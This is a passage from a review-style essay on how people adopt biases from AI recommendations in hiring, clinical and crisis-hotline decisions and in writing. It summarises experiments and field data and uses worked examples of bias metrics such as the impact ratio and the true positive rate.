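Few existing trials can answer this question. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose trials that start and stop the assistance at different times for different people, while others always or never have it. Researchers can then compare, for example, how people handle the fiftieth case when they have had the AI from the beginning with how others handle it when they are seeing the AI for the first time. Wang and Baiocchi call the difference between the two groups' results the habituation effect.

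This design separates the effect of experience from the effect of the cases, but it doesn't show which part of the experience mattered. To find out, researchers would also have to vary the order of the early errors while keeping their number the same, and separately vary the number. They would need short and long early phases, and would have to give some participants feedback so that even novices could recognise the errors. They could test the role of prior beliefs by telling people different things about the tool's accuracy beforehand. Everyone would then judge the same later suggestions, some easy to check and some not, and the main measure would be how many of the wrong ones they accepted. Only some participants should rate their trust along the way, since being asked about it may make people more watchful.

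If the second account is right, people who began with a run of successes will accept more of the later errors, including ones they could easily have caught. If people only learn from errors, their later reliance will depend on how many early errors they were able to recognize, but not on the order in which those errors came. If reliance depends mainly on effort, making suggestions easier or harder to reject will change it more than the tool's record of successes and errors will.

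Public data from the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues may already contain part of the answer. Participants saw the tool's attempts either from the simplest diagram to the most complex or in reverse. The failures were all at one end of that range, so some people saw them first and others saw them last. Anyone could compare the two groups' bids at the same error rate. However, participants saw a summary of the tool's error rate before bidding, which may have weakened any first impression.

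## What happens when accepted suggestions carry a hidden bias

A hidden bias is harder to catch than a single error because it shows only across many suggestions. For example, recruiting software might recommend men more often than equally qualified women, even though each recommendation looks reasonable on its own. If managers accept most of the recommendations, the employer ends up favouring men even if no manager wants to.

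How much of the tilt gets through depends partly on how often people follow the software. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with equally good qualifications apply for jobs, and the software recommends 60 of the men and 40 of the women. A manager who would have chosen 50 of each follows the software in 70% of cases and decides alone in the rest. If *f* is the share of cases in which the manager follows the software, the gap between the men's and women's selection rates is

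$$\text{final gap} = f \times \text{software's gap} + (1 - f) \times \text{manager's own gap}$$

This comes to 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 14 percentage points, because the manager selects 57 men and 43 women.

The formula assumes that the manager is equally likely to follow any suggestion, but the result also depends on which suggestions the manager rejects. Unbiased software would have recommended 50 men and 50 women, so the bias helped ten men and hurt ten women. The table shows what happens if the manager overrides the software on ten of the 200 applicants.

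| Suggestions the manager overrides | Men selected | Women selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the men who gained and five of the women who lost | 55 | 45 | 10 points |
| Ten at random | 59 | 41 | 18 points |
| Ten recommended women | 60 | 30 | 30 points |

The manager follows 95% of the suggestions in every row, yet the final gap ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 times the software's gap.

The last row describes a manager with a bias of their own. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021), a theoretical paper, models a decision-maker who uses the machine's prediction to update existing beliefs. In that model, a manager who expects less of women would still rate a woman below a man after seeing the same prediction for both, so fair software doesn't guarantee fair decisions.

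### Choosing job candidates with a biased tool

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) measured how much of an AI's racial bias people pass on. Their 528 American participants, recruited online, completed 1,526 usable screenings for 16 occupations. Eight of the occupations, such as nurse practitioner, paid about $110,000 to $135,000 a year, and the other eight, such as housekeeper, paid about $30,000 to $35,000.

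In each screening, participants had four minutes to read five men's resumes and choose three men to interview. Two of the qualified candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified. Names and memberships of student or community groups indicated race. The four qualified resumes were about equally good, according to ratings from 40 other people. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two men from one racial group and one from the other. The study measured how often participants chose both white candidates.

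The first screening had no AI. In the other three, which came in random order, a green check or red cross next to each candidate showed a simulated AI's recommendation. When neutral, the AI recommended one candidate from each group. When severely biased, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. When moderately biased, it either preferred white men at the same rate as three real language models had in a simulated screening, or reversed that preference.

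| Simulated AI | AI's preference for white candidates, high-paid jobs | Participants' preference, high-paid jobs | AI's preference for white candidates, low-paid jobs | Participants' preference, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white men | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favours other men | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
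| Severely favours white men | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severely favours other men | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Choices were roughly even without AI and with neutral AI. With biased AI, they moved most of the way towards the AI's preference, whichever group it favoured. Thirteen of the 16 comparisons between biased AI and either no AI or neutral AI were statistically significant, and the three exceptions all involved moderate bias.

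The 90% figure is the share of screenings in which the favoured group got two interview places and the other group got one. About 95% of the favoured candidates therefore got an interview, compared with 55% of the equally qualified candidates in the other group.

People seem to have resisted severe bias a little more than moderate bias. By the formula above, the results imply that participants followed the severely biased recommendations in about 67% to 81% of screenings and the moderately biased ones in 83% to 100%. The moderate figures are less certain because they come from smaller differences. In the University of Washington's account of the study, Kyra Wilson says people accepted the AI's biases unless those biases were obvious.

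The design also gave participants little reason to disagree with the AI. They had to drop one of four equally good candidates, and a recommendation is a reasonable way to break a tie. People would have better grounds to overrule the AI if the candidates clearly differed. But employers often have to choose between similarly qualified candidates, and a small bias in the recommendations can then decide who gets an interview.

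### Low ratings and a test of unconscious bias

After the task, 52.5% of participants rated the quality of the recommendations as good, and 48.9% said the recommendations had been moderately important to their decisions.

Even people who rated the recommendations as poor followed many of them. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-paid jobs, these people were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than when they had no AI. People who called the recommendations unimportant shifted their choices by 49.3 points when severe bias went against common stereotypes, but by only 4 points on average when it matched them, with white men recommended for high-paid jobs and other men for low-paid ones.

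Each participant gave a single rating to three sets of recommendations, one of them neutral, so a low rating may not have applied to the severely biased set. The analysis was also exploratory, but its result is consistent with the persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which many people followed an adviser they had rated as unreliable.

Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before the screenings and the rest afterwards. The test times how quickly people sort faces or names together with words such as "competent" and "unworthy", and employers use similar tests in unconscious bias training. People who took it first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-paid jobs, and 12.6 points less likely to favour Asian men for low-paid jobs.

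These results are weak. The overall link between the timing of the test and the type of job was significant (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons were. The estimates also combine screenings with and without AI, so they suggest that people chose less stereotypically after the test but don't show that people became better at resisting a biased AI. Test scores did not predict people's choices.

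### Instructions and warnings in a crisis

Clinicians can also pass on a bias that they don't show when working alone. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of eight calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, but they were supposed to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was white or African-American and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

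Adam and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,000 short sentences that made it suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Without AI, participants were not significantly more likely to call the police on these men. Some participants were shown the model's output as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Among clinicians given these instructions, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion was not mentioned. Among non-experts given them, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. If someone calls the police on 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 means they call the police on about 40% of African-American men.

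Other participants saw a description instead, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". Their decisions showed no significant racial or religious bias.

The descriptive flags worked largely because people stopped following the model. An instruction from the biased model to call the police multiplied the odds of doing so by 2.82 for clinicians and 3.82 for non-experts, while a flag from it had no detectable effect on either group. Non-experts did not respond significantly to flags from an unbiased model either, so they lost any help it could have given.

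Clinicians did respond to the unbiased model's flags, which multiplied their odds of calling the police by 1.57, so they may have been rejecting biased suggestions selectively. But the biased model recommended calling the police more often overall, and Adam and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that clinicians may have found this unreasonable without noticing whom it singled out.

The two versions differed in how often they gave advice as well as in wording. People who got instructions saw a recommendation on every call, while the descriptive version showed nothing when the model predicted no risk of violence. The effect may come partly from showing less advice. In MIT's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Adam says that presenting biased models' advice differently can limit the harm but won't necessarily eliminate it.

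### Biased diagnoses

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested a bias that made diagnoses wrong. They gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Because pneumonia is a plausible diagnosis for any one patient of that age, the pattern appears only across several cases.

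Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray influenced each prediction. For the biased models, these highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Among clinicians who saw the heatmaps, the biased models lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. The difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat.

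A hospital that tracks only overall accuracy could easily miss this harm. Suppose a model is biased for one patient in ten and works normally for the rest. By these estimates, clinicians' overall accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points, while their accuracy for the affected patients would fall by 11.3 points. Overall accuracy would fall only if the bias affected more than about one patient in five.

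Later research has only partly repeated the two medical experiments. Wilson and colleagues found the same pattern as Adam and colleagues. In both studies, people's choices were roughly even until an AI told them what to choose, and then became biased. But Wilson and colleagues didn't compare instructions with descriptions. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) also studied AI advice, showing 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain who was either a white man or a Black woman. The trial varied the patient but not the bias of the advice, so it doesn't test either earlier finding.

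### Whether professionals reject the biased suggestions

People who often follow a biased tool could still remove much of its bias by rejecting the suggestions that reflect it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, studied whether this happens among 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

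The professionals knew which AI they had but were equally likely to follow either one, and they did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues reported that participants followed the AI 55% of the time. Someone who ignored the AI and chose at random would agree with it half of the time, so this is not heavy reliance. Participants also had some reason to follow a biased tool. Recruiters' pay, for example, depended on how well the person they hired had done at adding numbers, regardless of whether the choice was fair.

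Rejecting the AI's suggestions sometimes made decisions less fair. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and Gaudeul and colleagues report that people overrode its suggestions to suit their own discriminatory preferences. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

### Recruiters who made an AI's lists fairer

Professional recruiters in Denmark did better. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs from April 2023 to July 2025 at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each job, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could review this list before searching themselves, or skip it. They contacted about 23 candidates per job on average. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, so Kaya and Bogers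 used self-reported gender where they had it and otherwise inferred it from first names.

The bias metric is the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted (or the software recommended), divided by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and American employment regulators, as a rule of thumb, treat anything below 0.8 as unacceptable.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
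|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations, all jobs | 0.699 |
| Contacted when recruiters skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted when recruiters used the list | 0.854 |
| – chosen from the list | 0.791 |
| – found in their own searches afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters working alone were fairer than the software, and recruiters who used the list were the fairest of all. The ratio also rose as recruiters gave candidates more attention. When recruiters used the list, it was 0.734 for candidates who appeared on their screens, 0.783 for those whose details they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers conclude that more deliberation leads to fairer outcomes, which is plausible. But the search engine and the recommendation software largely determine who appears on the screen, so the rise shows that recruiters chose more fairly than the software did, not necessarily that a given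 recruiter would become fairer by taking longer.

The advantage of using the list may also come mostly from the kinds of jobs on which recruiters used it. They decided for each job whether to use the list, based partly on industry and difficulty. The software's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 on the jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.699 on all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 on the jobs where they skipped it. The recommendations were thus already about 0.03 fairer on the jobs where recruiters used the list, before recruiters acted on them. This could explain most of the 0.04 difference between 0.854 and 0.813.

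The ratios also compare women and men across the whole database, whether or not they were qualified for a particular job. A recruiter looking mostly for electricians would contact mostly men even without bias. A ratio below 1 is therefore not proof of discrimination, and comparisons within the same set of jobs are more reliable.

In one such comparison, covering the jobs where recruiters used the list, the software's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710, while the candidates the recruiters picked from the list had a ratio of 0.791. The recruiters therefore corrected part of the imbalance, even though they couldn't see anyone's gender. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the software learned its bias from a time when recruiters could still see names and photos. Recruiters who now see only qualifications and experience may find some of the men it recommends unconvincing.

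### Why the results differ

The recruitment data conflict less with the experiments than they seem to. For the same jobs, recruiters chose a lower proportion of women from the software's list (0.791) than from their own later searches (0.876), as one would expect if they corrected only some of the software's bias.

Professional experience is unlikely to explain why the recruiters did better than the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, where hiring experience made no detectable difference. The clinicians in the crisis experiment also became biased when they got instructions, and the professionals in Italy and Germany failed to stop the generic AI's discrimination.

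The task probably matters more. Wilson and colleagues made the candidates equally good, so participants had little besides the recommendation to help them choose. Jobindex recruiters compared people with different skills and could search for others the software had missed. They also faced a milder bias: the software recommended women at about 0.7 times the rate of men. When the experiment's "moderate" AI favoured white men, it recommended non-white candidates for high-paid jobs at about 0.36 times the rate of white ones. Recruiters could not see gender, while participants in the experiment could easily tell race from the resumes. No study has varied these features separately. Jobindex could answer part of the question by showing the list for a random selection of jobs.

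### How the bias might change with experience

Everyone in the four experiments was new to the particular AI system they used, and nobody used it for more than a dozen decisions. The experiments therefore show that a system's bias can affect decisions from the first day of use, but they don't show that new users pass on more of that bias than experienced users do. Wilson and colleagues randomised the order of the three screenings with AI and have released their data, so other researchers could at least check whether people followed the third set of recommendations less than the first.

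The explanations for early over-reliance lead to different predictions about the following months. If people become more selective only when they see errors, a hidden bias will do little to make them more selective, because no single case reveals it. If they check less as the tool becomes familiar, the bias in their decisions will grow even though the software stays the same. With the recruiting software from the first example, the gap would grow from 12 to 18 percentage points if a manager followed 60% of suggestions at first and 90% a year later. If effort and the interface determine what people accept, the gap should stay about the same.

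Jobindex is the only one of these cases with data over time. It introduced the software in 2023, so the early months show its use when it was new to the whole organisation. On jobs where recruiters used the list, the ratio for contacted candidates rose significantly over the 27 months, whereas growing complacency would have lowered it. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters learned the software's strengths and weaknesses.

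But the software's recommendations for those jobs also became significantly fairer, although nobody had retrained the model. Across all jobs, the ratio for its top recommendations rose by about 0.002 a month, or roughly 0.055 over the whole period, perhaps because the mix of people in the database changed. To find out whether recruiters learned anything, Kaya and Bogers would have to check whether the gap between the candidates the software recommended and those the recruiters chose from among them widened over time.

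## Why users fail to notice biased suggestions, and what remains afterwards

Suppose recruiting software recommends 60% of the men who apply and 50% of the equally qualified women. To tell this gap from chance, a user has to compare the two rates over many applicants. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

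where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The first *z* is 1.96, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are really equal. The second is 0.842, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the calculation is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.842)^2 \times (0.24 + 0.25)}{0.1^2} = 7.85 \times 49 \approx 385$$

The user needs to see 770 applicants, 385 men and 385 women, which would take more than 15 weeks at ten applicants a day. After two weeks, they would have seen about 50 men and 50 women and would have only a 17% chance of detecting the gap. In nearly one in five such samples, the software would recommend at least as many women as men.

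A larger gap is easier to find. If the rates were 60% and 40%, 95 applicants of each sex would be enough. But if only a tenth of the applicants were women, finding the original ten-point gap would take nearly 2,200 applicants. The user would also have to keep a tally and know which groups to compare. Someone who made ten independent comparisons like this on fair software would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

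### What a single case reveals

A user can spot a factual error in a single case, such as a drafted reply that promises a payment the policy doesn't allow. In the earlier example of a user learning by Bayes' rule, one wrong suggestion was 30 times as likely to come from the poor system as from the good one. But a recommendation for a man is only 1.2 times as likely to come from the biased software as from software that recommends half of everyone (0.60 ÷ 0.50).

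Users struggle to notice biased suggestions because each one looks reasonable on its own. Of every 60 men the biased software recommends, fair software would have picked 50, but nobody can tell which ten were picked because of the bias. Ground-truth feedback does little to help, since employers rarely hear any more about the people they rejected. In the hiring experiment, people saw the AI's recommendations on just 15 candidates. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) concludes from this experiment that people can't adequately identify and correct the AI biases that enter their decisions.

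People may be more sceptical when a single sentence shows the bias. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) asked 122 Spanish speakers to rate their agreement with statements about men and women. Some were stereotypes from Google's autocomplete, such as "Men suppress their feelings", and others were well-established facts written by people. Participants who knew nothing about the sources gave the stereotypes a median rating of 3 out of 5 and the facts a median of 4, perhaps simply because they recognised the facts as true. Telling participants that some statements came from AI did not significantly change their agreement with the stereotypes, but this was a weak test of labelling because they weren't told which statements came from AI.

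### Repeating an AI's errors without the AI

Suggestions can affect people's decisions even after the suggestions stop. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a fictitious disease. Participants diagnosed it from pictures of tissue by judging which of two cell colours was more common. Some also saw a label with a simulated AI's diagnosis. In the first two experiments, the AI was right on 50 of 60 pictures but wrong on all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

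This was a systematic factual error that anyone who looked carefully could catch, not a case of favoring one group of people over another. The table shows how often participants misclassified the 40/60 pictures in the second experiment (199 participants) and the third (197 participants).

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
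| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making the same errors after they stopped using it. Practising alone first did not protect people from the AI's errors once it was switched on, even though they had shown they could do the task. About 81% of participants in the third experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

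Some of these errors may have occurred because people needed time to start looking carefully again. But the unaided phase also included five new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had started with the AI classified an average of 3.72 of these five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.65 for those who had started alone. Careless looking would make people's answers more random, so this difference suggests that they had learned something from the AI.

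While the AI was on, participants also made more errors on the second five misleading pictures than on the first five. This would be expected if people checked the suggestions less over time, although Vicente and Matute say that fatigue could be responsible. The experiments show only that the AI's influence lasts for minutes, because the unaided phase came straight after the aided one, although Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term.

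### How people and AI amplify each other's biases

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) examines a bias that is harder to see in any single case. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

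The network amplified the bias because people's answers were unreliable. Suppose the training answers are random except that 53% of them are "sad". A program that always answers "sad" will match 53% of them, and no other strategy can do better. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on such answers, it answered "sad" every time. A network trained on almost perfectly accurate answers with the same bias did not amplify it.

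Another 50 people then judged new groups of faces. In each trial they gave an answer, saw the first network's answer and could change their own. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first 50 trials to 61.4% in the last 50 of the 300. People who saw other people's answers showed no significant drift. When the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, the share rose only to 55.3%, so people's beliefs about the source accounted for some of the effect. Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they ran it only once and did not train a new network on the second group's answers.

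In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. They worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always accurate, and another overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average. People's own estimates improved with the accurate algorithm and became more biased with the overestimating one, and the two effects were equally large relative to where people had started. Yet people said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

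The third experiment used real output from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which produced white men 85% of the time when asked for photos of a financial manager. Participants saw six faces, each of a different combination of race and sex, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the AI's images and 38% afterwards. The figure did not rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns. The people in the AI's images were identified as financial managers, so participants may have taken the images as evidence about who does the job.

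These results complicate the formula in the earlier hiring example, which assumed that the manager had no bias of their own. In a follow-up with the dot algorithm, people picked up about a fifth of its bias (5 points out of 25). If a manager picked up a fifth of the recruiting software's 20-point gap, or four points, the final gap would rise from 14 points to about 15. If the effect lasted, those four points would remain after the employer switched the software off. An employer who compared the manager's decisions before and after switching it off would then underestimate the software's effect.

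### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Text suggestions can also offer biased opinions. In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without an assistant, and the rest had one based on GPT-3, an early large language model, that suggested continuations whenever they paused. The researchers set it up to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

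People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Only 10% of the people whose views matched the assistant's, and 30% of those whose views did not, said that its suggestions were unbalanced. (The researchers asked about people's original views only at the end, when the assistant had already influenced them somewhat.)

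Seeing too few suggestions can't fully explain why so few people noticed the bias. About 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side. Someone who expected an even split and kept count would usually recognise the tilt within about 15 sentences. Writers of a short post may not have seen quite that many, but most of those who disagreed with the assistant had seen it suggest sentences opposing their view and still called it balanced.

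For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues had 19 people write with a similar assistant and then talk through a replay of their session. The interviews suggest that writers miss bias because they mostly ask themselves whether they agree with each suggestion, which doesn't reveal what the assistant is leaving out. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong". Writers felt in control because they could reject or edit any sentence, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered.

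Two participants became less careful while writing a single short post. One described reading every suggestion in full until the fourth sentence, then pressing Tab without reading to the end. Three others became frustrated with the assistant because its opinions or style didn't suit them. Repeated use therefore increased reliance among people who liked the suggestions, but not among everyone.

### Later evidence on autocomplete and warnings

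Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, ran two more experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that the first used an assistant that favoured standardised testing in schools. The assistant moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Autocomplete also changed opinions more than a list of the same arguments shown before people started writing.

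The second experiment is better evidence that individuals changed their minds, because the researchers had measured their opinions weeks earlier. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who used the assistant moved towards the views in its suggestions, while the opinions of those who wrote alone did not shift. Most people who saw the biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

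Warning people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work because similar ones had helped against misinformation. As Dolan notes, the research measured only short-term effects, so the opinions may have shifted back later.

Warnings did help with the tissue pictures. In the first experiment of Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 175 students did a similar task with a biased AI. Those who knew beforehand that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the misleading pictures while using it, compared with 29% for those who had no information about its accuracy. A more general warning also helped in a second experiment, but in a third, people with a warning and the AI still made more errors than people working alone.

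The difference between the tasks probably explains why warnings helped in only one of them. Someone who distrusts the AI's verdict on a tissue picture can look at the cells again. Checking whether a writing assistant's sentences are true may not reveal the bias, because each sentence can be true even if the overall selection is one-sided.

### What passes from a suggestion into a draft

Suggestions can shape a text even when the writer doesn't copy them. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and complete two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion and one without. They compared every response with the AI's suggestion for that task. The responses from people who had never seen the suggestion show how much similarity comes simply from writing about the same story.

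Word overlap between the response and the suggestion averaged 0.108 with AI and 0.093 without. This is the number of distinct words the two texts shared, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. A measure of how well their positive or negative tone matched rose from 0.040 to 0.092. Similarity in overall meaning did not rise significantly. The effects were strongest in an analytical task where the AI gave a complete answer, and weaker in a creative task where it gave only an outline. The tasks also differed, so the form of the suggestion may not be the reason.

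When asked how they had used the suggestion, 22 people mentioned its general direction and only 10 its wording. About 60% said they would have done the task differently without it. So a writer who rephrases every sentence may still keep the suggestion's direction or tone, along with some of its bias. The researchers had checked the suggestions for accuracy and left out anything misleading, so the study did not measure over-reliance.

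### Calibrated to accuracy but not to fairness

A user can judge a system's overall accuracy well and still not know where it goes wrong. In the warning experiment with tissue pictures, students who had no information about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22% on average, when the true rate was 17%. Students who were given a figure made worse estimates, of 27% or 35% depending on the wording, but followed the AI's errors less often. In Lee and See's terms, the first group had fairly good calibration on average but low specificity, because they did not trust the AI less on the pictures it got wrong.

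With a bias between groups, even knowing the system's accuracy for each group may not be enough. Suppose that half of the men and half of the women who apply for a job are suitable, and that the recruiting software from the start of this section treats them as follows:

| | 100 men | 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and recommended | 50 | 45 |
| Suitable but rejected | 0 | 5 |
| Unsuitable but recommended | 10 | 5 |
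| Unsuitable and rejected | 40 | 45 |
| Right suggestions | 90 | 90 |
| Total recommended | 60 | 50 |

The software is right 90% of the time for both sexes, but its errors with men are all in their favour, while half of its errors with women reject suitable applicants. A user who correctly estimates its accuracy at 90% for each sex has calibrated trust in its accuracy but cannot tell from that figure that it is biased. A user who learns from experience that the software is this accurate has good reason to follow it more often, and so passes on more of the bias.

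The results of hiring would strengthen that trust. If the employer hired everyone the software recommended, 86% of them would turn out to be suitable. The only clue to the bias would be that a higher share of the women hired were suitable, 90% compared with 83% of the men. By the same formula as before, the employer would need to hire about 405 men and 405 women to have an 80% chance of telling that difference from luck.

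## Whether showing users bias metrics helps

A recruiter who sees ten applicants a day could need months to notice that the software favours men, but the company that runs it can measure the bias from its records in seconds. An obvious remedy is to show the recruiter that measurement. Unlike a general warning that AI can be biased, a bias metric tells users which group the software favours and by how much. If people pass on the bias only because they can't see it, the metric should help from their first day with the tool.

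Showing users a bias metric helps only if they understand it, work out what it means for the applicant they are assessing, and then decide differently.

### Two metrics for the same tool

Suppose a tool screens 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and recommends 60 from A and 42 from B. The impact ratio divides the lower selection rate by the higher one:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{42/100}{60/100} = 0.70$$

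This is below the American regulators' threshold of 0.8.

Now suppose 50 of the applicants from A and 40 of those from B are qualified. The tool recommends 45 of the 50 and 36 of the 40, which is 90% of the qualified applicants in each group. This share is called the true positive rate, and by this metric the tool treats the groups equally.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and recommended | 45 | 36 |
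| Qualified but rejected | 5 | 4 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 15 | 6 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 35 | 54 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 42% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of rejected applicants who are qualified | 12.5% | 6.9% |

The metrics give different results partly because more of the applicants from A are qualified. Even a perfect tool would recommend 50 people from A and 40 from B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.80. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a doctoral thesis on hiring software, notes that a selection rate measures how often a tool picks people, not whether it picks the right ones.

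Equal true positive rates don't prove that the tool is fair, either. It recommends 30% of the unqualified applicants from A and only 10% of those from B, so its mistakes still favour A. The label "qualified" may also come from past managers' biased judgements. Researchers have proposed more than fifty fairness metrics, and a tool often can't satisfy several of them at once.

An employer can calculate the impact ratio as soon as the tool has made its recommendations. To calculate the true positive rate, the employer must know which rejected applicants were qualified, which employers rarely find out. The impact ratio is therefore easier to show early in a rollout, but it doesn't take qualifications into account.

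Both metrics are also designed for yes-or-no recommendations, while recruiting software often produces a ranked list. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) explains that such metrics fit rankings imperfectly because recruiters pay much more attention to the top candidates. If a tool shortlists ten people from each group of 100 but puts all ten from A first, the impact ratio is a perfect 1, but a recruiter who reads only the first ten names sees no one from B.

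### What to do about one applicant

A recruiter who knows the impact ratio is 0.70 would naturally give the benefit of the doubt to an applicant from B whom the tool has rejected. Accepting six more people from B would raise the ratio to 0.80. But only four of the 58 rejected applicants from B are qualified, so six chosen at random would include fewer than one qualified person on average.

The recruiter would do better to recheck the people the tool recommended from A, a quarter of whom are unqualified. Rejecting eight of those 15 would raise the ratio to 0.81 without adding anyone unqualified.

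With a different tool, the benefit of the doubt would be the right response. Suppose 50 applicants from B were qualified and the tool recommended only 32 of them, plus ten unqualified ones. The impact ratio would still be 0.70, but 31% of the rejected applicants from B would be qualified. A recruiter who knows only the ratio can't tell which situation they are in.

Knowing that the true positive rate is 90% in both groups gives the recruiter a reason to leave the recommendations alone, but it doesn't help them judge a particular applicant. Both metrics are more useful to someone who can change the tool or decide how closely to check its output. Accepting or rejecting someone because of their race or sex to improve a ratio may also be illegal.

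### Finding a bias without understanding the metric

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested whether people without technical training can read such numbers. They built a dashboard for software that suggests vacancies to job seekers, and filled it with 10,000 invented candidates whose records contained biases by age, gender and language fluency. For each group, the dashboard showed the impact ratio, three other metrics and an overall score. Users could change how much each metric counted towards the score.

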